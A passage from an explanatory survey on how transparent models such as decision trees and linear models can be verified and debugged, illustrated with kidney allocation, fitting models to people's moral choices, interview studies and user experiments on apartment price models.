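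These results support the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they do not show whether linear models or trees are better. They are about how hard a model is for a computer to analyse, rather than for a person to understand. A tree with a million leaves still counts as easy, because computing time is measured against the size of the tree. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse worst cases and single decisions, and they do not claim to settle what interpretability means. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to explanations of a model's overall logic. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to groups of models that decide together, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) to additive models.

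### Redundant conditions in a tree's explanation

People often treat the path through a tree as the explanation of a decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that a path can include conditions that played no part in settling the answer. The following tree has the same logical structure as one of their examples:

1. Does the patient have dependents? If so, accept. If not, go to question 2.
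2. Is the case urgent? If so, go to question 3. If not, refuse.
3. Has the patient waited five years? If so, accept. If not, refuse.

A childless patient with an urgent case and a six-year wait gets a place. The path to this decision contains three conditions: no dependents, an urgent case and a long wait. But the tree would also have accepted this patient with dependents, so the urgency and the wait are enough. Someone who read only the path might think that being childless had helped, when in this tree it can only count against a patient.

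A program can remove such conditions by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether a leaf with a different answer becomes reachable. If none does, the condition is redundant and stays out. Izza and colleagues prove that this procedure takes polynomial time and report that it takes negligible time in practice. No further condition can be removed from the resulting explanation, but a different explanation might be shorter. Their result is therefore compatible with Barceló and colleagues' finding that the smallest sufficient reason is hard to compute.

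Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in trees built by several learning programs, in trees published in textbooks and research papers, and even in trees that programs had optimised to be small. They also prove that the redundant part of a path can be arbitrarily larger than the rest of the path. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports redundancy in trees trained on many datasets, including one on reoffending.

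They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That seems too strong for debugging, since a program can remove the redundancy almost instantly without changing the tree's decisions. But their work shows that reading a path is not always enough to learn why a tree made a decision. A shortened explanation also doesn't rule out problems elsewhere in the tree. Dependents are irrelevant to the decision for the patient above, but they determine the outcome for every patient whose case isn't urgent.

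### Turning a network into a tree to verify it

If trees are easier to check than networks, one option is to train a network, turn it into a tree and verify the tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with an algorithm called VIPER. Their experiments used games and simple control tasks, not moral decisions, but they show what a proof can add to testing.

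VIPER starts with a neural network that has learned a task by trial and error. It records the network's moves as it plays and trains a tree on them. The tree then plays, often reaching situations that the network would have avoided, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each. It then trains a new tree on all the moves collected, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

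VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score in the video game Pong. An older method needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Bastani and colleagues also measured how much the positions and speeds in a situation could change before the tree chose a different move. This took under three seconds for each of five situations. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, ran a less precise version of the check on a neural network. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

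In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to train a tree to play a simplified version of Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. They then wrote the tree and the game's physics as a logical formula and had a program search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that led to a safer move in such cases. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses, given the game's physics and certain limits on where the ball starts and how fast it moves. Each check took less than five seconds.

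This is debugging followed by proof that the correction worked. But Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not have this fault; the tree acquired it while learning to imitate the network. They could not tell whether the network had other faults, and the proof about the tree does not apply to the network.

The trees can also become large. On a task of controlling a simulated running animal, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and performed slightly worse than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing trees too deep for people to follow. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that smaller trees could perform as well. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents.

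Newer network verification tools, such as α,β-CROWN and Reluplex's successor Marabou, can check much larger networks than Reluplex could, so the gap may now be smaller than the 2018 running times suggest. Designers can also build some guarantees into networks. In the kind of network that Barceló and colleagues studied, greater need can never lower the score if no weight on any path from need to the output is negative.

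### What a proof leaves open

To prove that a model obeys a moral rule, someone must first write the rule in terms of features. "Treat patients fairly" is too vague for a program to check. Even "more need never lowers priority" can be checked only after the hospital chooses a feature to represent need, such as the urgency score.

That choice can be wrong. If doctors routinely record an urgency of 6 for some patients whose true urgency is 9, these patients may rank below others who need a kidney less, even though the proof still holds. The proof also holds if the rule itself is mistaken. If someone thinks that dependents should count, a proof that the model ignores them will not change their mind.

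Proving that a formula satisfies a rule can guarantee less than it seems to, even if the rule is good and the data are accurate. The rule about need compares only patients who are identical in every other respect, and real patients rarely are. Suppose a formula adds 0.1 to a patient's score for each point of urgency and 0.1 for each year of life gained. It satisfies the rule because both weights are positive. But if a patient with three more points of urgency would typically gain five fewer years from a transplant, that patient would typically score 0.2 lower. Needier patients would then usually rank lower, even though the formula never penalises need itself. Whether this is a fault depends on how the hospital wants to balance need against benefit.

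### How a proxy brings back a deleted feature

A proof that a model ignores a feature does not rule out proxies. Suppose that past committees gave patients with dependents an extra 0.5 points, and a hospital now wants to fit a new linear model to their scores without this bonus. It deletes dependents from the data. However, the data still record whether each patient has a family health insurance plan, which had no influence on the committees. Of 100 patients, half have dependents:

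| | Family plan | No family plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 40 | 10 |
| No dependents | 10 | 40 |

For simplicity, assume that the other features are unrelated to either fact. Among the 50 patients with a family plan, 40 received the old bonus, so their average bonus was 0.4 points. Among the 50 without a plan, 10 received it, for an average of 0.1. Fitting the new model gives the family plan a weight of 0.3, the difference between these averages.

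Patients with dependents now get an average of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points from the family plan, and patients without dependents get 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The gap between the groups is 0.18 points, so 36% of the old bonus has returned. A closer proxy, shared by 49 of the 50 patients with dependents and only one of the others, would bring back 92%. The proof about dependents would still hold for the new model, because changing the number of dependents on a patient's record would not affect the score.

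The new model also scores some patients more oddly than the old one did. Ten patients with dependents get no points because they lack a family plan, while ten childless patients get 0.3 points for having one.

In this example, the hospital could avoid the problem by fitting the model with dependents included and then deleting that term. The fitted model would assign the bonus to dependents and give the family plan a weight of zero. The hospital could also detect the proxy by comparing the average scores of patients with and without dependents. Both methods require the hospital to keep data on the feature it wants to ignore.

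### Whether simple models are less fair

Making a model simpler usually means ignoring some facts about people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions this has a cost in fairness as well as in accuracy. They consider an institution that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Their main assumptions are:

- Each applicant has a true value, such as how well they would do at a college. It depends on their features but not on which of two groups they belong to.
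- One group is disadvantaged. Among applicants with higher true values, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is always higher.
- A simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a decision tree does. Everyone in a cell receives the cell's average true value as their score.
- At least one cell contains applicants with different true values, and no two averages are equal by coincidence.

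In the paper, a model's efficiency is the average true value of the people it admits, and its equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The first theorem is that for every simple model, some more complex model does at least as well on both measures no matter how many applicants the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some number of applicants admitted.

They illustrate the idea with a college that stops reading essays in order to simplify admissions. Suppose it has 200 applicants, 100 from each group, and 50 places. The numbers are fictional:

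| Grades and essay | True value | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades, strong essay | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Good grades, weak essay | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Poor grades, strong essay | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Poor grades, weak essay | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If the college looks only at grades, the 100 applicants with good grades are tied and it has to choose among them at random. It could instead start with the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both good grades and strong essays, and then choose at random from the others with good grades. Here is how these and two other rules compare:

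| Rule | Average true value | Disadvantaged applicants admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 8.0 | 15 |
| Grades, but strong disadvantaged applicants first | 8.2 | 19 |
| Grades and group | 8.3 | 0 |
| Grades and essays | 10.0 | 10 |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem requires. It does so by treating members of the two groups differently, which may be illegal in some settings. If the college read everyone's essays, it would admit better applicants but fewer disadvantaged ones than if it looked only at grades. The theorem therefore implies that some more complex model would be better on both measures, not that every more complex model would be fairer. The better model may have to use group membership.

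Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing this because institutions often deliberately take disadvantage into account, such as geographic disadvantage. They add that lawmakers need to know what would be lost by banning the use of group membership.

The "grades and group" row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem. When the college reads essays, group membership adds no information about an applicant's value. When it ignores essays, applicants with good grades have an average value of 8.3 if advantaged and 7.3 if disadvantaged, so a college that cares only about efficiency has a reason to favour the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, any simplification that ignores group membership creates this incentive.

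They see a parallel in a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on policies that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect, possibly because some employers used race to guess at the missing information.

A strict limit on size can strengthen the incentive further. In another of their examples, an applicant is suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications. Suppose advantaged applicants have a 90% chance of having each one and disadvantaged applicants a 10% chance. If a tree can use only one feature and must select half the applicants, selecting by a single qualification produces a group that is 91% suitable. Selecting by group membership raises this to 97%, although membership has no effect on suitability. If the law forbids using group membership, a learning program may use a close proxy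 instead.

How much these theorems count against transparent models depends partly on the size of the effect, which the theorems don't establish. The proof of the first theorem often moves only a tiny fraction of applicants, so the guaranteed improvement could be negligible. The improved model also requires applicants' true values, which an institution has to estimate from limited data, and a complex model may fit noise in that data instead of real differences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise this as a good reason to prefer simple models, but maintain that choosing them still reduces equity.

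The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average value for one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group's average is 0.174 and the other group's is 0.182, but a simple model that uses one feature and group membership ranks disadvantaged applicants higher at each value of that feature. No other model improves on this simple model in both efficiency and equity.

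Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems cover decision trees but not linear models, which can give a different score to every combination of features. The researchers leave open whether similar results hold for linear models. The theorems also assume that each person has a true value for the model to approximate, so they apply to only some parts of a moral decision. For example, they can cover a prediction of how many years a patient will gain from a kidney, but not the weight a committee gives those years.

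## Models fitted to people's moral choices, and interviews about their reasoning

A committee could set the weights in the kidney formula by hand, but people often struggle to say how many years of life a dependent is worth. They find it easier to say which of two patients should get a kidney, so researchers collect many of these pairwise comparisons and use a program to estimate the weights from them.

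### From choices to weights

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive score p and predicts how often people will choose one option over another:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three patients, a, b and c. Suppose 100 people compare each pair, and 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. With these scores, the model predicts 64%, 71% and 59% for the three comparisons. Each prediction is off by about one percentage point because the model has only two free scores to match three percentages.

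The model becomes linear if the logarithm of each patient's score is a weighted sum of features. Writing s for that sum, the formula turns into

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Statisticians call this logistic regression. In the worked example, patient A had 2.4 points and patient B had 2.1. If those totals came from a fitted model, the model would predict that people choose A about 57% of the time.

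Doubling every weight in the kidney formula leaves the ranking of patients unchanged but raises the prediction for A from 57% to 65%. A large weight on dependents can therefore mean that a person cares a lot about dependents, or just that the person answers consistently. Anyone comparing two people's fitted models should look at the ratios between weights before concluding that one of them cares more about a feature.

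### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who would donate a kidney but is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors, and a program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break the ties using people's moral judgments rather than priorities that committees tend to set ad hoc.

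The researchers first asked 100 people online which patient attributes should and should not count. Among the answers naming attributes that should count, 80 concerned age (which the survey had mentioned as an example), 53 concerned health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 concerned general health, and only 18 concerned dependents. They kept the top three, so their model has no weight for dependents, and a reader could not tell from the model alone that some people thought dependents should count.

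Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. These values give eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, which gave 8,092 choices. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem was chosen in 94% of their comparisons, and the patient with the opposite profile was chosen in 6%. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later put the same 28 comparisons to language models.

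Freedman and colleagues fitted the scores in two ways, once with a separate score for each profile and once with a linear model that has a weight for each attribute. In the linear model, cancer divides every patient's Bradley-Terry score by the same number. In the separately fitted scores, cancer divides the score by 4.2 for a young patient who rarely drinks, but by only 2.9 for a young patient who drinks heavily. The linear model cannot show this difference, some of which may be due to chance.

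The researchers then ran 20 simulations of five years of matching, using the separately fitted scores to break ties. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients with the best profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the worst. Almost all of the effect was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. Someone debugging this system should therefore check the order of the eight profiles first, since errors in the scores that preserve the order would do little harm.

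Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They also combined everyone's answers into one set of scores. Because people disagree, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes a different way of combining answers. If half of a group gives dependents a full point and the other half gives them nothing, a pooled model may assign a weight near 0.5, which nobody in the group uses.

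Researchers still use this approach. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) fits a separate linear model to each person's choices and then combines the models. In one example, the choices come from 137 people who judged Moral Machine dilemmas with 24 features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies preference elicitation to heart transplants.

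### A separate model for each person

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of model on individual people's choices about which patient should get a kidney. The choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The first study provided about 383 answers from each of 15 people, and the second provided about 330 from each of 40 people. Patients in the first study differed in their dependents, the decades of life they would gain, their past drinking and their past crimes. Patients in the second differed in their elderly dependents, the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

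For each person, the researchers fitted every model to 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The table gives the average share of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear) | .90 | .89 |
| Additive | .87 | .84 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | .86 | .85 |
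| Two-stage | .90 | .90 |

The linear model did at least as well as the neural network in both studies, which supports Rudin's view that transparent models can match opaque ones on data with meaningful features. Trees did clearly worse. The additive model also did worse than the linear one, even though its curves can be straight lines, probably because it had only a few hundred answers from each person and fitted some of the noise.

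Cousins and colleagues devised the two-stage model. The first stage converts each feature of a patient into points, using a rule learned for that feature. They call these rules "editing rules", after the idea in psychology that people simplify information before they compare options. A rule might give one point for any number of dependents, or ignore crimes. The second stage adds up each patient's points and favours the patient with more.

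This is close to an additive model, with two differences. Each curve must either never fall or never rise, which makes the model less able to fit noise. The curve for one feature can also change with the value of one other feature, so that years of life might count only for patients without dependents. The model resembles a small decision tree with an additive model at each leaf.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how people choose:

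1. The order in which someone sees the two patients makes no difference.
2. The chance of choosing X over Y and the chance of choosing Y over Z together determine the chance of choosing X over Z.
3. For any patient, there could be another who would make the choice as close or as lopsided as one likes.
4. The effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone.

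The first three assumptions imply that each patient has a single score and that the choice depends on the difference between the scores. Adding the fourth gives an additive model. The two-stage model relaxes the fourth so that some features can interact. A linear model needs all four and also assumes that every extra unit of a feature counts the same. It can therefore misdescribe a person in more ways, even when its predictions are good.

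The rule that curves never change direction can also be wrong. The obesity scale in the second study started at "underweight", so the rule would not fit someone who favoured patients of normal weight over both thinner and heavier ones.

### Why accuracy did not reveal the fault

Participant P4 in the first study was harder to predict than most. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's choices, the linear model 76% and the tree 70%. According to the two-stage model, P4 cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about crimes. The first dependent mattered far more than the second. Extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. P4 also appeared to apply cut-offs to drinking and decades of life in some circumstances.

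The linear model showed only which features mattered most and that crimes barely counted. It gave each dependent the same weight and gave decades of life the same weight for every patient. None of those weights looks wrong, and the gap of two percentage points in accuracy is smaller than the variation between test splits. The tree was the least accurate of the three models, but it showed the jump at the first dependent and the link between dependents and decades of life. A researcher choosing between the two standard models by accuracy would have kept the linear model, even though the tree was more informative.

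A small example shows how a linear model can miss a threshold at so little cost. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents, and the records show zero, one or two. A linear model can approximate this with 0.5 points per dependent:

| Dependents compared | Difference in the person's points | Difference in the model's points |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0 | 0 |
| Two against none | 1 | 1 |
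| One against none | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two against one | 0 | 0.5 |

If all three numbers are equally common, the model is exactly right in five of nine comparisons and off by half a point in the other four. That error changes the decision only when the two patients are otherwise close.

The model's error grows for patients unlike those in the data. It would give a patient with five dependents 2.5 points, while the person would still give one. At 0.1 points per year of life, the extra 1.5 points would offset 15 years. Tests on patients with two dependents or fewer could not have measured this larger error. A tester who suspected a threshold could look for it by asking the person to choose between patients who differ only in having one dependent or two.

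Nobody knows how P4 decided, because the study recorded only choices. The two-stage model's account is plausible, but its small lead in accuracy is weak evidence for the details. Better evidence comes from five simulated deciders, whose rules Cousins and colleagues wrote based on what people had said in interviews. The first, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses the patient who comes out ahead.

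The two-stage model found the jumps at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, which were hard to see in the linear model or the tree. It predicted only 76% of DM1's choices, compared with 74% for the linear model and 68% for the tree. But even DM1's own rule would often fail to predict the choice, because with that much noise a patient who is ahead by one point is chosen only 84% of the time, and a tie is decided at random. A model can therefore score low because the decider is inconsistent, even if the model is right.

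These simulations show that the method can find thresholds that exist, but not that real people use them. The method also did less well with DM5, the only simulated decider for which it failed to beat both the linear model and the neural network. DM5 counts the features on which each patient is ahead and chooses the patient with the higher count. Consider how this rule would treat three patients who differ in three features:

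| | Life years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient Y | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Patient Z | 5 | 5 | 1 |

X beats Y on life years and waiting time, Y beats Z on life years and dependents, and Z beats X on waiting time and dependents. No set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so no linear or additive model can reproduce the rule, however much data it has. The two-stage model, in the form that Cousins and colleagues fitted, can't reproduce it either.

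### Using a neural network to find what is missing

With enough data, researchers can search for missing terms more systematically. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) does this with choices from the Moral Machine. Many of a transparent model's largest errors in predicting people's answers are noise that no better model would remove, because people are inconsistent, so examining those errors alone is not a reliable way to find missing terms.

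Their method, scientific regret minimization, uses a neural network to separate the two. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Train a neural network on a very large set of choices, so that it learns most of what is predictable in them.
2. Fit a transparent model to the same choices.
3. Find the cases where the two models disagree most. The network's success suggests that these cases were predictable and that the transparent model missed something.
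4. Work out what the cases have in common, add a term for it to the transparent model, and repeat.

In this way they found that the transparent model improved when it included principles about how the two groups in a dilemma differ, for example in age or sex. This reverses the roles of the two models in surrogate modelling, because people use the opaque model to correct the transparent one, which is still the one they read.

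The method works only if the network predicts better than the transparent model. The Moral Machine has millions of choices, but the kidney studies have only a few hundred from each person, and there the network did no better than the linear model, so it could hardly have helped find P4's threshold. Pooling everyone's answers would supply more data but obscure the differences between people's thresholds.

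### What people say about how they decide

Keswani and colleagues asked people directly about their reasoning. In 2024 they interviewed 20 members of the public in the United States, asking them to imagine being on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Interviewees first discussed which features should count, then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs. In the first pair, two features that the interviewee considered relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because earlier participants had found them difficult. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

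Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or treated features in some other non-linear way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments.

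Each of these findings conflicts with a different assumption behind linear models:

| What some interviewees did | What a linear model assumes |
|---|---|
| Treated one dependent and two dependents alike | Each extra unit of a feature counts the same |
| Counted child dependents only if the patient was young | A feature's weight does not depend on other features |
| Ignored a small difference in waiting time | Every difference counts, however small |
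| Changed their minds about whether dependents matter | The weights stay the same |
| Wanted more information before deciding | The listed features are enough |

The first two conflicts are fairly easy to repair. A curve can represent a threshold on the number of dependents, and an if-then rule can restrict a feature to young patients. Ignoring small differences is harder to model. Suppose someone disregards any gap in waiting time of two years or less. They treat one and three years as equal, and three and five years as equal, but favour five years over one. A curve would have to give all three waits equal points, and then it could not favour the longest. The model needs a rule that compares the two patients directly.

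Keswani and colleagues accept that decision rules handle some of the non-linearity, and many interviewees described their reasoning in such rules. But they doubt that rules are sufficient, because covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of them, and each person would need their own cut-offs and ways of simplifying features. Rules also suit some people better than others. Eight interviewees settled difficult choices by a single prominent feature, which a short tree can express, while four added up points for each patient. A tree needs many branches to imitate a sum, which may partly explain why trees predicted so poorly in Cousins and colleagues' comparison. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with a linear model, for instance by applying a person's rules first and using the linear model when the rules do not settle the matter.

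Choosing different curves or rules will not solve the problems in the last two rows of the table. Two interviewees reversed their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. A model fitted to their earlier answers would accurately describe views they no longer held.

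The interviews also revealed people's reasons, which cannot be inferred from the weights even when the weights are right. Some people wanted to give heavy drinkers lower priority because they might not look after a new kidney, and others because they held drinkers responsible for their illness. Both views produce a negative weight on drinking. If doctors found that past drinking did not affect how long a transplant lasts, only the first group would have reason to delete the weight. Interviewees also differed on waiting time, which they took as a measure of urgency, of suffering already endured, or of whose turn it was. A committee has to know the reason for such a weight before deciding whether it is a fault.

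Some of the evidence favours linear models. Keswani and colleagues showed interviewees five descriptions of how people decide, including following their gut, using if-then statements and giving each feature a priority weight. Most said the priority weights were closest to their own approach, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The researchers put limited trust in these answers because many people confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

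Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of these habits is. The interviewees came from an online recruitment site, 13 of them were women, and they leaned liberal on social issues. None was deciding about a real patient. People may also misreport their reasoning or leave out considerations they are unaware of. The most important limitation for the case against linear models is that each person made only three choices, far too few to fit a model. The interviews therefore show that linear models misdescribe how some people say they reason, but not how many wrong decisions would result. The 90% accuracy in Cousins and colleagues' study suggests that wrong decisions may be few, at least for patients like those in the data, though that figure comes from different people, who were not interviewed.

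### When people disagree with themselves

All these methods judge a model against a person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues tested how stable those answers are. They asked people to make 60 choices between kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the order of patients and features shuffled. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding anyone who answered fewer than half of the questions.

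Participants hardly ever changed their answers to a comparison when nearly everyone agreed on it. When a comparison divided the participants, people gave something other than their own usual answer roughly 10% to 15% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated comparisons consistently.

People's inconsistent answers do not seem to come from carelessness. On each of the three divisive comparisons in the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. People were also less consistent when a linear model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. A Bradley-Terry model would predict this, since it expects a nearly even split when scores are close. However, the method may have produced part of this link,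 because the researchers estimated the model's weights from answers that included the inconsistent ones.

Close calls may not be the full explanation. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate linear model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout.

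| Average agreement between linear models | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Models fitted to different sessions with a perfectly consistent decider still disagree on about 10% of pairs, because each session provides so few answers. For real people, the disagreement was five to seven percentage points higher, which suggests that their way of deciding shifted from day to day. The last row shows almost as much disagreement between models of the same person as between models of different people, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The models of different people used up to ten times as many answers, so they contained less noise, and they would have agreed less if each had been fitted to a single session.

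A surprisingly large weight on obesity in a fitted model is hard to debug because the cause could be a lasting conviction, a passing mood or too little data. Asking the person again on another day takes little effort and can help distinguish these causes. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions whenever the stakes are high and the choices are difficult.

Difficult choices are also the most useful for fitting a model. If everyone would choose the same patient, the answer reveals little about the weights, while a close call shows where one feature begins to outweigh another. Some researchers therefore use active learning, in which a program picks each new question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the value of this method depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers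 vary. If the program assumes a linear model but the person uses a threshold, it may use its questions to estimate a weight that does not exist.

People can give inconsistent answers even when the way they decide is consistent. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their mind. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, the result still matters to the patients, so designers have to decide what the software should do when a person has no preference.

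### Which process a model should match

Keswani and colleagues argue that a model used for moral decisions should have process alignment, and some of their interviewees wanted this too. One worried that an AI system would not share their way of thinking and might rank priorities differently. Processes that agree on familiar cases can lead to different decisions on new ones, as the example of the patient with five dependents shows, so a difference in process may matter even when past decisions match. Cousins and colleagues argue that users have to evaluate the process itself because kidney allocation has no record of correct answers.

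A person's actual process may include habits they would not defend. The interviewee who treated one dependent and two alike had a moral reason, so a model that copies this habit reproduces a moral judgment. Others apparently ignored small differences between patients to make a hard choice manageable. A model that copies this shortcut may reproduce only the limits of human attention, since software can easily track six features without it.

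Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from choices alone, because a principled threshold and a lazy one produce the same answers. Keswani and colleagues want models to capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. Cousins and colleagues see merit both in matching the process people use and in matching an idealised version of it. The same question arises with the interviewees who confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. Their confusion spoils the data for a researcher studying how people think, but the recommended policy may be the better target for a hospital that wants a rule for allocating kidneys.

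One way to decide is to show people the model and ask whether they endorse it. P4 could look at a curve that rises sharply at the first dependent and then levels off, and say whether it reflects a conviction or an oversight. P4 would need a readable model to do this, which gives transparent models an advantage over neural networks even where the two predict equally well. But Cousins and colleagues did not show their curves to the people whose choices they had modelled, and they say that user studies are needed to find out how well people understand and trust them.

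## Experiments on whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes

Making a model's faults readable helps only if somebody notices them. In the kidney example, the committee sees at once that dependents carry a weight of 0.5, but the formula has only three weights and the committee is looking for faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* describes four experiments on how well ordinary users handle a transparent model. The researchers themselves noticed their model's excessive weight on bathrooms by reading it.

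### Four experiments with apartment prices

The researchers recruited 3,800 people in the United States online and asked them to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Nearly all had help from a linear model, which used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The two versions predicted the same price for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

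In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and saw the true price of each. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it prices this apartment $700,000 above an identical one with a single bathroom. It doesn't account for how odd three bathrooms are for one bedroom. Anyone who noticed this should have estimated a price well below the model's.

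People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But people who saw the weights of either version of the model corrected the price of the odd apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The table shows this comparison in all four experiments. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least as large as the one observed if showing the weights made no difference.

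| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| Second | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to typical American ones | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Third | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference (p = 0.847) |
| Fourth, without warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
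| Fourth, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The effect was modest. The test statistics imply that people who saw the weights and people who didn't differed by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and by about 0.35 in the second and in the fourth without the warning. If people's estimates follow a bell curve and we randomly pair one person from each group, the person who saw the weights would correct the price less in about 55% of pairs in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. If seeing the weights made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

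The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two groups' estimates for it differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but people who had seen the weights made estimates further from the actual selling price.

The model's fault affected people whether or not they could see its weights. On average, every group that had a model priced the odd apartments higher than a comparison group that worked without one. On ordinary apartments the model helped, though people would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw two simple weights did not follow the model more closely, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it in the first experiment.

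### Information overload

The researchers offer two explanations. One is information overload: a display full of numbers may distract people from the case's unusual features. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who had seen the weights guessed the prediction accurately, but the prediction was too high. The others tended to guess below it, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this mistake may have improved their own estimates.

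In the third experiment, the screen showed people's own first estimates instead. The gap disappeared, and among people who saw the weights, corrections to the model were better than before. Making an estimate first may have led them to look at each apartment properly. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or not, and the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase.

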